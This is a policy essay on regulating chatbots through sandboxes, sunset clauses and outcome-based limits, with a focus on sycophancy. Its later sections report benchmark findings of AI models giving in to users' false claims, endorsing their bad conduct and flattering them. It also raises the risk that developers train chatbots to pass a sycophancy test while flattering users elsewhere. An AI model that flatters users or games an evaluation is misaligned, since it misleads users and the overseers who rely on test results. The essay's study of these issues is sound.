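A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company tests a product under temporary, adjusted rules. It can give a regulator regular data on how a product behaves with users before millions of people use it. Most governments lack such data on chatbots. Sandboxes have helped young financial firms raise money, but there is little evidence that they have improved the rules or made customers safer. Utah arranged a trial of a mental-health chatbot and passed a law on such chatbots within a few months of each other, but officials had drafted most of the law before the trial could produce results.

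### How a sandbox works

The idea of a regulatory sandbox came from clinical trials of medicines. Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, proposed adapting such trials to finance, as Ahern (2025) recounts in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first sandbox in 2016. By the early 2020s more than 70 jurisdictions had one, according to Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*.

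Utah's legislature created an AI sandbox in 2024, and the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how it works. A company tells the office what its product does, who would use it and which Utah rule hinders it. If the product is medical, outside clinicians and a working group of the state's medical licensing board review the proposal, and most applicants have to revise theirs several times. Both the office and the head of the agency that regulates the activity must sign off on a trial.

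The agreement relaxes the named rule for that company only. The state may waive the rule, reduce the fine for breaking it, or give the company time to correct a breach before any penalty. All other laws still apply, and patients can still sue for malpractice.

Safeguards loosen in stages. In a trial of an AI system that diagnoses and treats mild acne, two doctors must at first approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. The company can apply for lighter supervision if the doctors agree with the system at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and the system never misses a condition that should have made it stop. Doctors then review prescriptions weekly, after they are issued, and later check at least 10% of them each month. The company sends the office monthly safety reports. It must report a serious incident within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full human review.

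A trial can last 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, by up to a year each time. When the trial ends, the old rule applies to the company again unless the legislature or the agency has changed it. By then the regulator is supposed to know whether the rule prevents harm or only blocks a useful product, and what a better rule would require.

How much the regulator learns depends partly on how many cases are reviewed. In another Utah trial, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Doctors review 250 renewals in each group of drugs before the company may ask to send later ones straight to pharmacists. If the doctors find no dangerous errors in those 250, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1.2%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.988 to the power of 250).

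### The British evidence is about money

The best evidence so far comes from the FCA's sandbox. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering it. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%, an increase that would raise a 20% chance to 30%. Firms that entered were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

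Simply comparing these firms with all others would be misleading, because the FCA may have picked firms that were already promising. To address this, the researchers compared firms already in the sandbox with firms that the FCA admitted in later groups through the same selection process. The working-paper version, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), also compared participants with similar firms that never entered.

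This removes much of the bias but probably not all of it. A firm may apply to a sandbox when it is ready to expand, and might have raised more money then anyway. The results also come from one industry in one country.

The likely explanation is that admission reassures investors. *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*, the researchers' summary on VoxEU, explains that investors know less about a new financial product than its founders do and are unsure how regulators will treat it. But admission could reassure investors even if the FCA learned nothing from the trial. The extra money may also be why more of the firms survived.

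Funding and survival therefore don't show whether a sandbox improved regulation or made people safer. Researchers could show that it improved regulation by tracing a rule change to a finding from a trial. To show that it made people safer, they would have to compare customers' losses or complaints with those at similar firms outside the sandbox. A second study of the British sandbox, by Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), reports benefits that spread beyond the participants, but it too is about industry growth.

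Ahern finds little research on whether sandboxes work, and reports that policymakers disagree on whether sandboxes have increased competition. Sandboxes also take up a lot of officials' time to help a few firms. An innovation hub, where a regulator answers companies' questions, may help many more firms, and sooner.

### Utah wrote its law before the results came in

Utah's AI office chose mental health as its first subject in 2024. Some chatbots were offering something close to therapy, and their makers did not know whether this was legal without a therapist's licence. On 2 December the office signed its first agreement, with ElizaChat, whose app helps teenage students manage their emotions and relationships (TechBuzz News, 2024).

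The agreement let ElizaChat introduce the app in stages in participating school districts. If the app strayed into a conversation that only a licensed therapist may legally hold, the company had 30 days to fix it, according to Digital Policy Alert. The office's page on *ElizaChat* adds that parents must consent, the app must alert trusted adults to high-risk cases, and the company must report regularly on safety and outcomes.

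The trial could hardly have shaped Utah's law on mental-health chatbots, H.B. 452, which took effect on 7 May 2025, only 156 days after the ElizaChat agreement. The office's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report*, which announced the agreement, already proposed a ban on selling users' data, limits on advertising, a duty of disclosure and legal protection for careful developers. Officials had based these proposals on a survey of licensed professionals, a listening tour and focus groups. The report estimated that about 5% of Utah's therapists had seen AI harm a client. The office's later account, *Policy Work*, credits research and stakeholder engagement with informing the law and does not mention the trial.

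Interviewing people was much faster than running an experiment. Utah went from creating the office to enforcing a law in about a year. The interviews also revealed disagreements that a trial might have missed. Clinicians tended to stress the risks, while people with experience of mental illness often stressed easier access to help, according to the SCI Institute's *Utah Charts a New Path for Regulating Mental Health AI*.

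The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (H.B. 452, 2025) requires a mental-health chatbot to disclose that it is an AI before a person first uses it, when the person returns after more than a week, and whenever the person asks. The company may not sell what users tell the chatbot or use that information to target advertisements for other products. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500.

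None of this restricts flattery. The closest provision is an optional defence for companies accused of practising therapy without a licence. A company can use it if it has filed a written safety policy with the state and followed it. The policy must explain how the company tests the chatbot before and after release, and how it puts users' mental health and safety ahead of engagement and profit. The office had proposed requiring companies to put users' well-being ahead of engagement, but the legislature made this a condition of the defence, so a company that does not want the defence can ignore it. *Governing AI for Mental Health* criticises the law for making its clinical safety measures essentially voluntary.

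The trial has produced few public findings since then. Zach Boyd, the office's director, said ElizaChat was sharing data and discussing safety with the state. Government Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director* described this as educational for the office but reported no results, and the office's page on the trial gives none either.

The prescription trial has had more visible effects. The office originally let Doctronic move to lighter supervision after 250 renewals in total, but later required 250 in each group of drugs. It also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list of drugs that the system may renew. The medical licensing board had raised concerns about supervision of the prescribing trials, which may have contributed to the changes. The office could make them by amending a contract, without waiting for the legislature.

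A broader law may follow. On 24 November 2026, about 13 months after Doctronic's trial began, the office posted a draft law on clinical AI for the 2027 legislative session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft would let AI systems act without a clinician's prior review only inside the sandbox, and checking a sample of the outputs would not count as review. This time the trials came before the draft, but that does not prove that officials used the results. The state is also expanding the programme, and in October it announced agreements with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others (KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026)).

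Some companies may not need a trial. Utah now also offers "joint interpretation agreements", in which the office and the relevant agency formally clarify how existing law applies to a product (Better Utah Institute). For a company that only wants to know whether its chatbot counts as a therapist, this could be quicker than a trial and would put nobody at risk.

### Sandboxes in the EU, Britain and Washington

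Articles 57 to 63 of the AI Act cover sandboxes, other real-world testing and help for small companies. Every member state must set up at least one sandbox, alone or with other states. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus has postponed it as part of a wider delay to the Act. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues note in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) that the Omnibus makes many other changes to the sandbox rules. Spain chose to run a pilot before the deadline and planned to publish technical guides from it, so that companies outside the pilot could learn from the first participants.

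Utah uses its sandbox to relax old rules that may not suit AI, while the EU uses its sandboxes mainly to help companies comply with a new law written for AI. An EU participant that follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act, but it must still obey data protection and consumer law. It is less clear how far authorities can relax the Act's own duties. Buscemi and colleagues think authorities may grant temporary exemptions from duties such as keeping documentation, whereas Ahern reads the Act as leaving almost no room for this.

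Ahern doubts that many companies will want to join a sandbox. A company must reveal confidential details to officials, and it receives an exit report rather than a certificate. Other authorities must take the report into account when they assess the product, which may save time. But a company that follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard recognised for this purpose, is legally presumed to comply. Once such a standard exists, following it may be easier than joining a sandbox.

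Governments may also struggle to run sandboxes, because officials need to understand AI models, product safety and fundamental rights, and few authorities have staff with all of this knowledge. Countries may interpret the same duty differently, and companies could then apply wherever the interpretation suits them best. Ahern wants the European Commission to coordinate the national sandboxes before this happens. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues agree that legal certainty is the long-term goal, but warn against fixing every detail too early, because officials and developers work out what a vague duty means partly by testing it.

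Britain and the United States have considered looser models. In October 2025 the British government proposed an AI Growth Lab, where companies could test products while regulators temporarily relaxed particular rules. The American government's AI Action Plan calls for sandboxes under agencies such as the FDA and the SEC, as Buscemi and colleagues note. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, went further by proposing two-year waivers from federal rules that companies could renew for up to ten years in total. China's interim measures on human-like AI also promote a sandbox platform.

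### Is a sandbox deregulation in disguise?

Critics worry that a sandbox lets companies escape rules while appearing to be supervised. Customers may see a company in an official programme and wrongly assume that its product is safe, which some call risk-washing. London Capital & Finance gained credibility from its FCA authorisation in much the same way. The British funding study gives the worry some support, because if admission to a sandbox impresses professional investors, it may also impress ordinary users.

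Praise from companies can add to the suspicion. In the Utah office's *Testimonials*, ElizaChat's chief executive, Dave Barney, thanks the office for a "regulatory relief contract" that let the company develop products "without fear of regulatory risk".

The office replies that its agreements are narrow, temporary and public. They waive only the rules they name and are not endorsements. Participants in its medical trials must carry insurance or be able to pay claims themselves, and ElizaChat received no exemption from consumer protection law. A practical argument for some relief is that if the law forbids a product completely, nobody can collect evidence on whether the ban is sensible.

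This answer works well for the acne trial, where doctors check every prescription at first and supervision is reduced only if the system performs well enough. It is weaker where the public cannot see what the state learned, as with ElizaChat so far. The charge applies poorly to the EU's sandboxes, which relax the rules so little, and best to the SANDBOX Act. A ten-year waiver under that Act would be closer to an exemption than an experiment, because it would cover about 52 personality updates at OpenAI's earlier pace of one every ten weeks.

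### Could a trial detect sycophancy?

A small trial could measure how often a chatbot flatters people, though less precisely than a random sample of conversations from many users. If 200 students each receive 50 replies, the replies to the same student tend to resemble one another. If the correlation between those replies is 0.05, the 10,000 replies give about as much information as 2,900 unrelated ones (10,000 divided by 1 + 49 × 0.05). The trial could still measure a 2% rate of flattery to within about half a percentage point.

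The regulator could not rely on whether students liked the replies, since OpenAI's trial users seemed to like the GPT-4o update. A better test would be to ask the chatbot each question twice, posing as users with opposite opinions, and count how often it agreed with both. But this test needs no real users, so a regulator with access to the model could run it before release without a sandbox.

A sandbox adds evidence of how the replies affect people, but having few users seriously limits that evidence. The table gives the chance that a trial would include at least one seriously harmed user, at three invented rates of harm.

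| Rate of serious harm | Trial with 200 users | Trial with 30,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 user in 100 | 87% | almost 100% |
| 1 user in 1,000 | 18% | almost 100% |
| 1 user in 10,000 | 2% | 95% |

A harm that affects one in 10,000 users would affect 50,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, yet a trial with 200 users would almost certainly miss it. Even if one student in the trial came to harm, the regulator could not be sure that the chatbot had caused it. The regulator could learn more by randomly giving some students a less flattering version and comparing the two groups, but that would require still more students.

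The safeguards also change what the trial measures. ElizaChat must alert a trusted adult when a student seems at high risk, and that adult may prevent the harm that the regulator wants to count. This safeguard is plainly right for the students, but it means regulators can learn little from a good result in a supervised school trial about how an ordinary chatbot affects a teenager who talks to it alone at night.

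Dependence may take longer to develop than a trial lasts. In a 12-month trial that expands in stages, a student who joins in the ninth month provides only three months of data. The state could extend the trial, but the chatbot would probably keep changing. At OpenAI's earlier pace, students would go through about five updates in a year and 15 in the three years that Utah allows. If some of them became dependent, it would be hard to tell which version had caused it. The company could keep one version unchanged, but the students would then miss any safety improvements, and the results would apply to a version that was already out of date elsewhere.

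Regulators may also struggle to attract the companies that matter most. ElizaChat applied because it needed relief from licensing law. A company that can already release a flattering chatbot to the public needs no such relief, so it has little reason to let officials monitor it.

A regulatory sandbox could help clarify a law against flattery by AI products. Under New York's S9051B, for example, a company that wanted to offer teenagers an encouraging AI tutor might be unsure how much praise was legal. A state with such a law could let the company try the tutor with a few hundred students, have teachers judge a sample of its replies, and publish examples of acceptable and unacceptable praise. The trial would be too small to reveal rare harms, but it could help define flattery within one school term.

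## Do sunset clauses keep rules up to date?

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This stops an outdated rule from surviving by default, but the deadline may arrive before anyone knows whether the rule worked. In 2026 the US Congress and the EU each let an important temporary law expire while still arguing over its renewal. A duty to review a law and collect data on it carries less risk, although officials can neglect a review more easily than an expiry date.

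### Four ways to limit a law in time

Legislators can limit a law in time in four main ways, which differ most in what happens if they later fail to act.

| Device | How it works | If the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | The law ends on a set date | The rule disappears |
| Mandatory review | Officials must evaluate the law by a set date | The rule continues |
| Experimental law | The rule applies temporarily to some people or places, and researchers compare them with others | The trial ends and the old rule returns |
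| Delayed start | The rule binds nobody until a set date | The rule takes effect |

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that laws responding to newly recognised risks should usually expire automatically. Legislators who act early know little about the risk, and a second vote lets them use what they have learned since. The drawback is that supporters have to assemble a majority again each time the law expires.

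In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), Sofia Ranchordás compares sunset clauses with experimental laws and regards both as ways for legislators to learn. An experimental law treats similar people differently for a while, which is hard to justify unless the comparison is good enough to learn from. Finland ran such an experiment in 2017 and 2018, paying a basic income of €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people. They worked about six more days a year than the comparison group. But the government tightened its benefit rules halfway through, which affected the two groups differently, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. An experiment on chatbots could have the same problem whenever a company updated its model.

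*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends periodic review because regulators know little about a technology when it first emerges and the technology then keeps changing. It borrows the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's idea that regulation is itself a kind of technology, with its own risks.

A delayed start gives companies time to comply and officials time to write the details. But it produces no evidence about the rule's effects, because nobody has to follow the rule yet.

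### Sunset reviews in American states

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 36 states had one by the early 1980s. These laws set end dates for agencies and licensing boards, so each had to justify its existence every few years. Colorado's first reviews reportedly cost more than the state saved by abolishing three small boards. By 1990, about a dozen states had repealed or suspended the process, according to a survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney. The reviews took up a lot of legislators' time, and most agencies survived them.

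Texas kept its process and has abolished or merged more than 80 agencies since 1977. It renewed many more with changes to their powers, which is closer to the aim of a sunset clause on a chatbot rule. But the deadline also gave politicians a bargaining tool. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the state's medical board, because the renewal was caught up in a dispute over other bills. Nobody seriously wanted to abolish the board, and the governor had to call a special session to save it.

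### Surveillance powers that expired in name

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from companies in the United States. Congress enacted it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Critics mainly object that officials may search the collected messages for Americans' communications without a warrant.

The 2024 renewal is good evidence for sunset clauses. Congress extended the power for only two years and attached 56 reforms, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The government needed a vote, so those who wanted reforms had a chance to demand them.

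In April 2026, with the law due to expire again, the House rejected a five-year renewal and an 18-month one before Congress agreed on an extension to 30 April (Michigan Public, 2026). That day Congress approved another six weeks (Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). The law lapsed on 12 June. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames President Trump for tying the renewal to a voting bill he could not pass.

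The lapse didn't stop the surveillance. A court authorises the collection for a year at a time, and *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explains that the agencies may continue until the current authorisation runs out. The court had approved a new authorisation in March. In mid-November Congress had still not decided whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that privacy advocates objected to a vote before the newly elected members took their seats.

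More data would probably not have ended this dispute, which is about what the Constitution requires. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that some federal judges have supported a warrant requirement while the surveillance court has rejected it. The two sides will still disagree at the next deadline.

### The EU's message-scanning exemption

Some email and messaging companies voluntarily scan users' messages for child sexual abuse material. In December 2020 a change in EU telecoms law brought these services under strict confidentiality rules, which left the scanning without a clear legal basis. Facebook stopped scanning in the EU. Reports of suspected abuse there fell by more than half over the following months, according to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects them.

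The EU adopted a temporary exemption in July 2021 while it worked on a permanent law. The Commission proposed the permanent law in May 2022, but Parliament and the Council had still not agreed on it by July 2026. In the meantime, they moved the exemption's expiry date from August 2024 to 3 April 2026.

The Commission proposed a further extension on 19 December 2025, 105 days before the deadline. Negotiations failed on 16 March, and the exemption expired at the deadline (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail*, 2026). In July the Parliament voted to restore it, but not for end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read (European Parliament, *Combating child sexual abuse*, 2026). The national governments accepted this on 23 July (Council of the EU, *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26*,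 2026). By then the exemption had been out of force for 111 days.

The deadline did produce a change, since defenders of encryption won an exclusion they might not have obtained otherwise. Whether that justified the gap depends on how one weighs private communication against detecting abuse.

The new exemption lasts until 3 April 2028. Under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), companies must report each year how much data they scanned, how many cases they found, how many users complained and how often the technology was wrong. They must use a standard form so that officials can compare the answers. Governments must count the children identified and the offenders convicted. The earlier exemption also required reports, but the Commission concluded in 2023 that the available data were insufficient to judge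 whether the scanning was proportionate.

The timing is less well designed. The Commission's evaluation is due 18 months after the exemption takes effect, in about late January 2028, little more than two months before the exemption expires. The last renewal took 216 days from proposal to approval. If the Commission waits for its evaluation before proposing another extension, the exemption may well lapse again.

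### Expiry and review in AI laws

Colorado has rewritten its AI law without needing a sunset clause. In May 2024 it passed one of the first broad state laws on AI, aimed at discrimination by systems that help decide matters such as hiring and lending. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators delayed it to 30 June (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that had passed in 13 days (FastDemocracy, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

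The original law never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan 2026, *A view from DC*), so legislators replaced it without any evidence of how it worked. The new version mainly requires companies to tell people when automated systems influence important decisions about them, and gives them some rights to correct data and ask for a human review. EPIC complains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the new version exempts many of the industries likely to use such systems.

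The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains one expiry clause. Until 1 January 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if correction is possible. After that, the law becomes stricter unless legislators renew this grace period, so the need to campaign falls on companies rather than consumers.

From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many companies received the grace period and how many missed its deadline. But the reporting duty is in the same subsection as the grace period and expires with it, so legislators can expect only two reports before the expiry date. The counts also won't show whether companies were less careful because they expected 60 days' grace. The legislature expected the justice department to need less than half of one extra staff position for the whole Act.

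Utah's AI Policy Act of 2024, which created the state's AI office, was due to expire in May 2025. That year the legislature extended it to July 2027 and narrowed its rules on when a business must disclose that a customer is talking to an AI. The expiry date may have prompted these changes, though Utah often amends its AI laws anyway.

Other AI laws rely on review alone. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires a state department to recommend each year from 2027 whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but only the legislature can make the changes. Article 112 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to consider once a year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. The Commission can add some high-risk uses itself but can only propose new prohibitions. It must also evaluate the whole Act by August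 2029 and every four years after that. At OpenAI's earlier pace of one personality update every ten weeks, a company would make about 21 updates between full evaluations.

A scheduled review may also come too late for an unexpected change. Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, recalls that the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act classified systems by their purpose, which made little sense for ChatGPT because people can use it for almost anything. Parliament added rules for general-purpose models, which was easy only because the Act had not yet passed. Schrepel concludes that a law also needs triggers for revision and a clear procedure for carrying it out.

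### A two-year sunset on a sycophancy rule

Suppose a state's ban on sycophancy towards minors takes effect on 1 January 2027 and expires on 1 January 2029. In those two years, a company that updated its chatbot every ten weeks would update it about ten times. A company that released a model every six months would release four, and one that released a model every month would release 24.

The legislature would have much less than two years to learn from them. New York's S9051B took 274 days from introduction to signature. If a renewal took as long, legislators would have to introduce it by 2 April 2028.

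| Date | Step | Updates since the rule began, at one every ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2027 | Measure sycophancy without the rule | 0 |
| January to December 2027 | Collect data | 5 |
| January to March 2028 | Analyse and publish the results | 6 |
| 2 April 2028 | Introduce the renewal bill | 6 |
| 1 January 2029 | The rule expires unless renewed | 10 |

The baseline matters most, because nobody can later sample conversations that companies have deleted. The state would need about 10,800 unrelated replies from before the rule, and as many from after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sycophantic replies from 2% to 1.5%. It should also require companies to keep a working copy of each version, including its system prompt, so that officials could put the same questions to old and new models, even if researchers designed a better test later. Some questions should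 stay secret, or developers could train a chatbot to pass the test but still flatter users elsewhere.

The state would also need a comparison group. If sycophancy towards teenagers fell from 2% to 1.4% in the state and from 2% to 1.7% in states without a ban, the ban might account for 0.3 percentage points of the fall. But a company might find it easier to change its chatbot everywhere. Sycophancy would then fall equally in both groups, and the ban would seem useless even if it had caused the whole improvement. Companies' records of why they made each change would help to show whether the ban was the reason.

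Legislators would want surveys of teenagers' dependence on chatbots and records of serious complaints, collected the same way from the start, because a lower rate of flattery would not prove that anyone was better off. They would also need data on drawbacks, such as how often a chatbot withheld deserved encouragement or an age check shut out an adult. Stating in advance what result would justify renewal would help prevent each side from choosing the figures it liked.

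### Waiting out the rule and lobbying against it

A company may ignore a temporary rule, hoping it will soon expire. Suppose an age-check system costs $10 million and would avoid $4 million a year in expected penalties. The system would pay for itself in two and a half years, so it is worth building under a permanent law but not under a two-year one. Rewriting a system prompt costs far less, so companies have little reason to wait out a rule they can satisfy that way.

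Slow enforcement makes it more attractive to wait for a temporary law to expire. The first EU fines under the Digital Services Act came about two years after each case opened, which is as long as the imagined ban would last. A temporary law should therefore state that officials can still punish violations committed before it expired.

Grace periods further shorten a law's useful term. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado to delay its new rules, including those for chatbots, until at least 12 months after publishing the final text (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Colorado had promised only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", which the Chamber thought too vague to plan around. The request is understandable because companies don't yet know their exact duties, but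 a 12-month delay would use up half the term of a two-year law.

Renewal also gives lobbyists another opportunity to change a rule, and privacy advocates have used renewals to win changes in both Washington and Brussels. Lobbyists also target permanent laws, as they did in Colorado, but opponents of an expiring rule can end it by delaying its renewal, without having to pass a repeal. This is a particular problem for a rule protecting teenagers, who are poorly organised compared with the companies that make chatbots.

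A permanent rule with a mandatory review can provide the same data as a sunset clause, without accidental lapses or an expiry date for companies to wait for. But officials can take years over a review, as the Federal Trade Commission did with its children's privacy rule, or legislators can ignore it. A stronger version would require the regulator to publish its data and a recommendation by a fixed date, and the legislature to vote on that recommendation while the rule stayed in force.

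Expiry dates remain useful for the parts of a law that are likely to go out of date, such as rules that name a training technique. A legislature could let a list of banned techniques expire after two years but make the ban on flattery permanent. It could also put expiry dates on exemptions and grace periods, as Colorado did, so that users would have more protection if it failed to renew them in time.

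## Could the law set a limit on sycophancy and leave the method to companies?

An outcome-based standard sets the result a company must achieve and leaves the method to the company. For example, a law might allow sycophancy in no more than 5% of a chatbot's conversations, and each developer could retrain its model, rewrite the system prompt or try something new to meet that limit. But researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy, and the same chatbot can pass or fail depending on who judges its replies and how long the conversations last. A numerical limit could work only if the law, or a regulation under it, also specified the test.

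### When outcome-based standards work

Lawyers also call these rules performance standards. A typical one caps the pollution a factory may emit without specifying which filter it must install. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, the law professor Cary Coglianese argues that such standards depend on a government's ability to specify, measure and monitor the result, which is often harder than their supporters admit. The regulator must also be able to trace a bad result to the company that caused it. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) warns against treating performance standards as a panacea, though he does not reject them.

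New Zealand's building code shows what can happen when a bad result takes years to appear. From the early 1990s the code required walls to keep water out and left the design to builders. Many of them fixed smooth cladding over untreated timber, which rotted if water got behind the cladding. Inspectors could not tell whether a new wall would still be dry ten years later, and some building companies had closed by the time owners noticed the damp. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) puts the number of leaky and mouldy buildings at up to nearly 90,000. Leaving the design to builders was only one cause, along with weak inspection and poor materials.

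The American limit on nitrogen oxides from cars was precise, and laboratories could test whether cars met it. Volkswagen evaded it for seven years with software that recognised the laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on only while the test was running. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. The evasion lasted until researchers measured emissions from cars as they were driven. Volkswagen then faced a $14.7 billion judgment, according to Coglianese and Nash in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. They note that regulators had seen a similar case in 1998, when makers of heavy diesel engines agreed to pay $83 million. Those engines had also passed in the laboratory and then allegedly switched to dirtier settings on the road.

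Britain is now trying a much broader standard in finance. Since July 2023 the Consumer Duty has required firms to deliver good outcomes for customers in product design, price and value, customer understanding, and support. The Duty sets no general numerical limit, but firms must collect data to show how their customers fare. An early case concerned GAP insurance, which tops up a motor insurer's payout when a car is written off. The FCA found that firms paid out only 6% of premiums in claims, and in early 2024 firms agreed to suspend sales. It is harder to say whether customers are better off overall, because interest rates and prices were changing at the same time.

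The FCA could act on such a vague duty because it had an informative figure and the power to demand more. A chatbot regulator would need a comparable measure of sycophancy.

### Experts disagree about what counts

In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers use the word for very different behaviours. Some mean that a chatbot accepts a user's false claim. Others mean that it praises users, comforts them when they ought to hear criticism, or leaves out the arguments against their opinions. Forty-four of the papers covered open agreement with a checkable claim, while only one covered subtle deference to a user's supposed abilities.

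The researchers then asked 106 experts to rate 24 kinds of behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, but language that merely conveyed deference averaged 0.21, close to neutral. About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy was a significant problem, but they agreed much less about which behaviour was sycophantic. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, the score was 0.18 for a single expert's ratings and 0.96 for the average of all 106. A large panel could therefore give a regulator a fairly stable definition, but a court that heard one expert from each side might hear two different definitions.

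Legislators have tried to avoid this problem by defining sycophancy by its effects. The version of California's SB 1119 that Ye and colleagues examined covered behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". This definition is closer to what the public cares about than a count of compliments. However, an inspector can tell from a transcript that a chatbot praised a teenager's plan, but usually not whether the praise impaired her choice.

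### Three kinds of test

Researchers mostly measure whether a chatbot gives in to users on factual questions, whether it sides with a user who has behaved badly, or how freely it praises.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the first. Each test started with a question that contained a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. A second AI model played a stubborn user who kept arguing for the false claim, choosing among 24 tactics such as emotional appeals. A third model judged each reply, and the test ended when the chatbot adopted the claim as its own or had held out for 25 turns. The researchers used 100 questions with false assumptions and 100 based on stereotypes. The table shows the share of questions on which each model adopted the claim.

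| Model | False claims, within 5 turns | False claims, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

These figures overstate how often ordinary users meet the problem, since few people argue a single point for 25 turns. In a few of the failures on false claims, the model simply didn't know the answer in its first reply. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own score. Still, ignorance explains little of the result. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct answer in 50% to 89% of the failures they analysed. That suggests the fault lies in how developers train their models, which they control.

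For the second kind of test, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used 2,000 posts in which people asked a Reddit forum whether they had behaved badly and the forum decided that they had. Eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others still affirmed the person's conduct in 51% of cases on average. Most of those models are now old. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, used a related measure on newer ones, counting the arguments a model offered for and against what a user was already inclined to do. They tested 102 models besides their own, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for than against, and the imbalance had not changed significantly since 2024.

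Anthropic's own audit scores unprompted excessive praise, agreement and contrition from 1 to 10 (lower is better). *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports averages of 1.60 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.77 for Claude Opus 5, over about 4,000 test investigations each. On that scale both models look almost free of sycophancy. The scores can't be converted into Tang's percentages or compared with the forum test, because each measures something different.

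Tests that cover the same models do not always rank them alike. According to Ye and colleagues, Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation in personal advice. *PARROT* (2025) notes that the parts of another benchmark, Syco-bench, correlate only weakly with one another, at less than 0.3. Even two closely related measures of giving way had a correlation of just 0.51 in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026). In SPINE, however, the four commercial models ranked in the same order for facts and for stereotypes.

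A law with a single sycophancy score would reward companies for whichever behaviour the test included. A legislature worried about teenagers who ask for advice should choose a test of advice, even though researchers have more experience of testing facts. It should also expect scores to rise and fall between model generations. According to *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0.

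### What sycophancy does to people

A limit on sycophancy is worth enforcing only if the behaviour does harm. In *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues published some of the strongest evidence that it does. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute where most outsiders would have thought them wrong. Each read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

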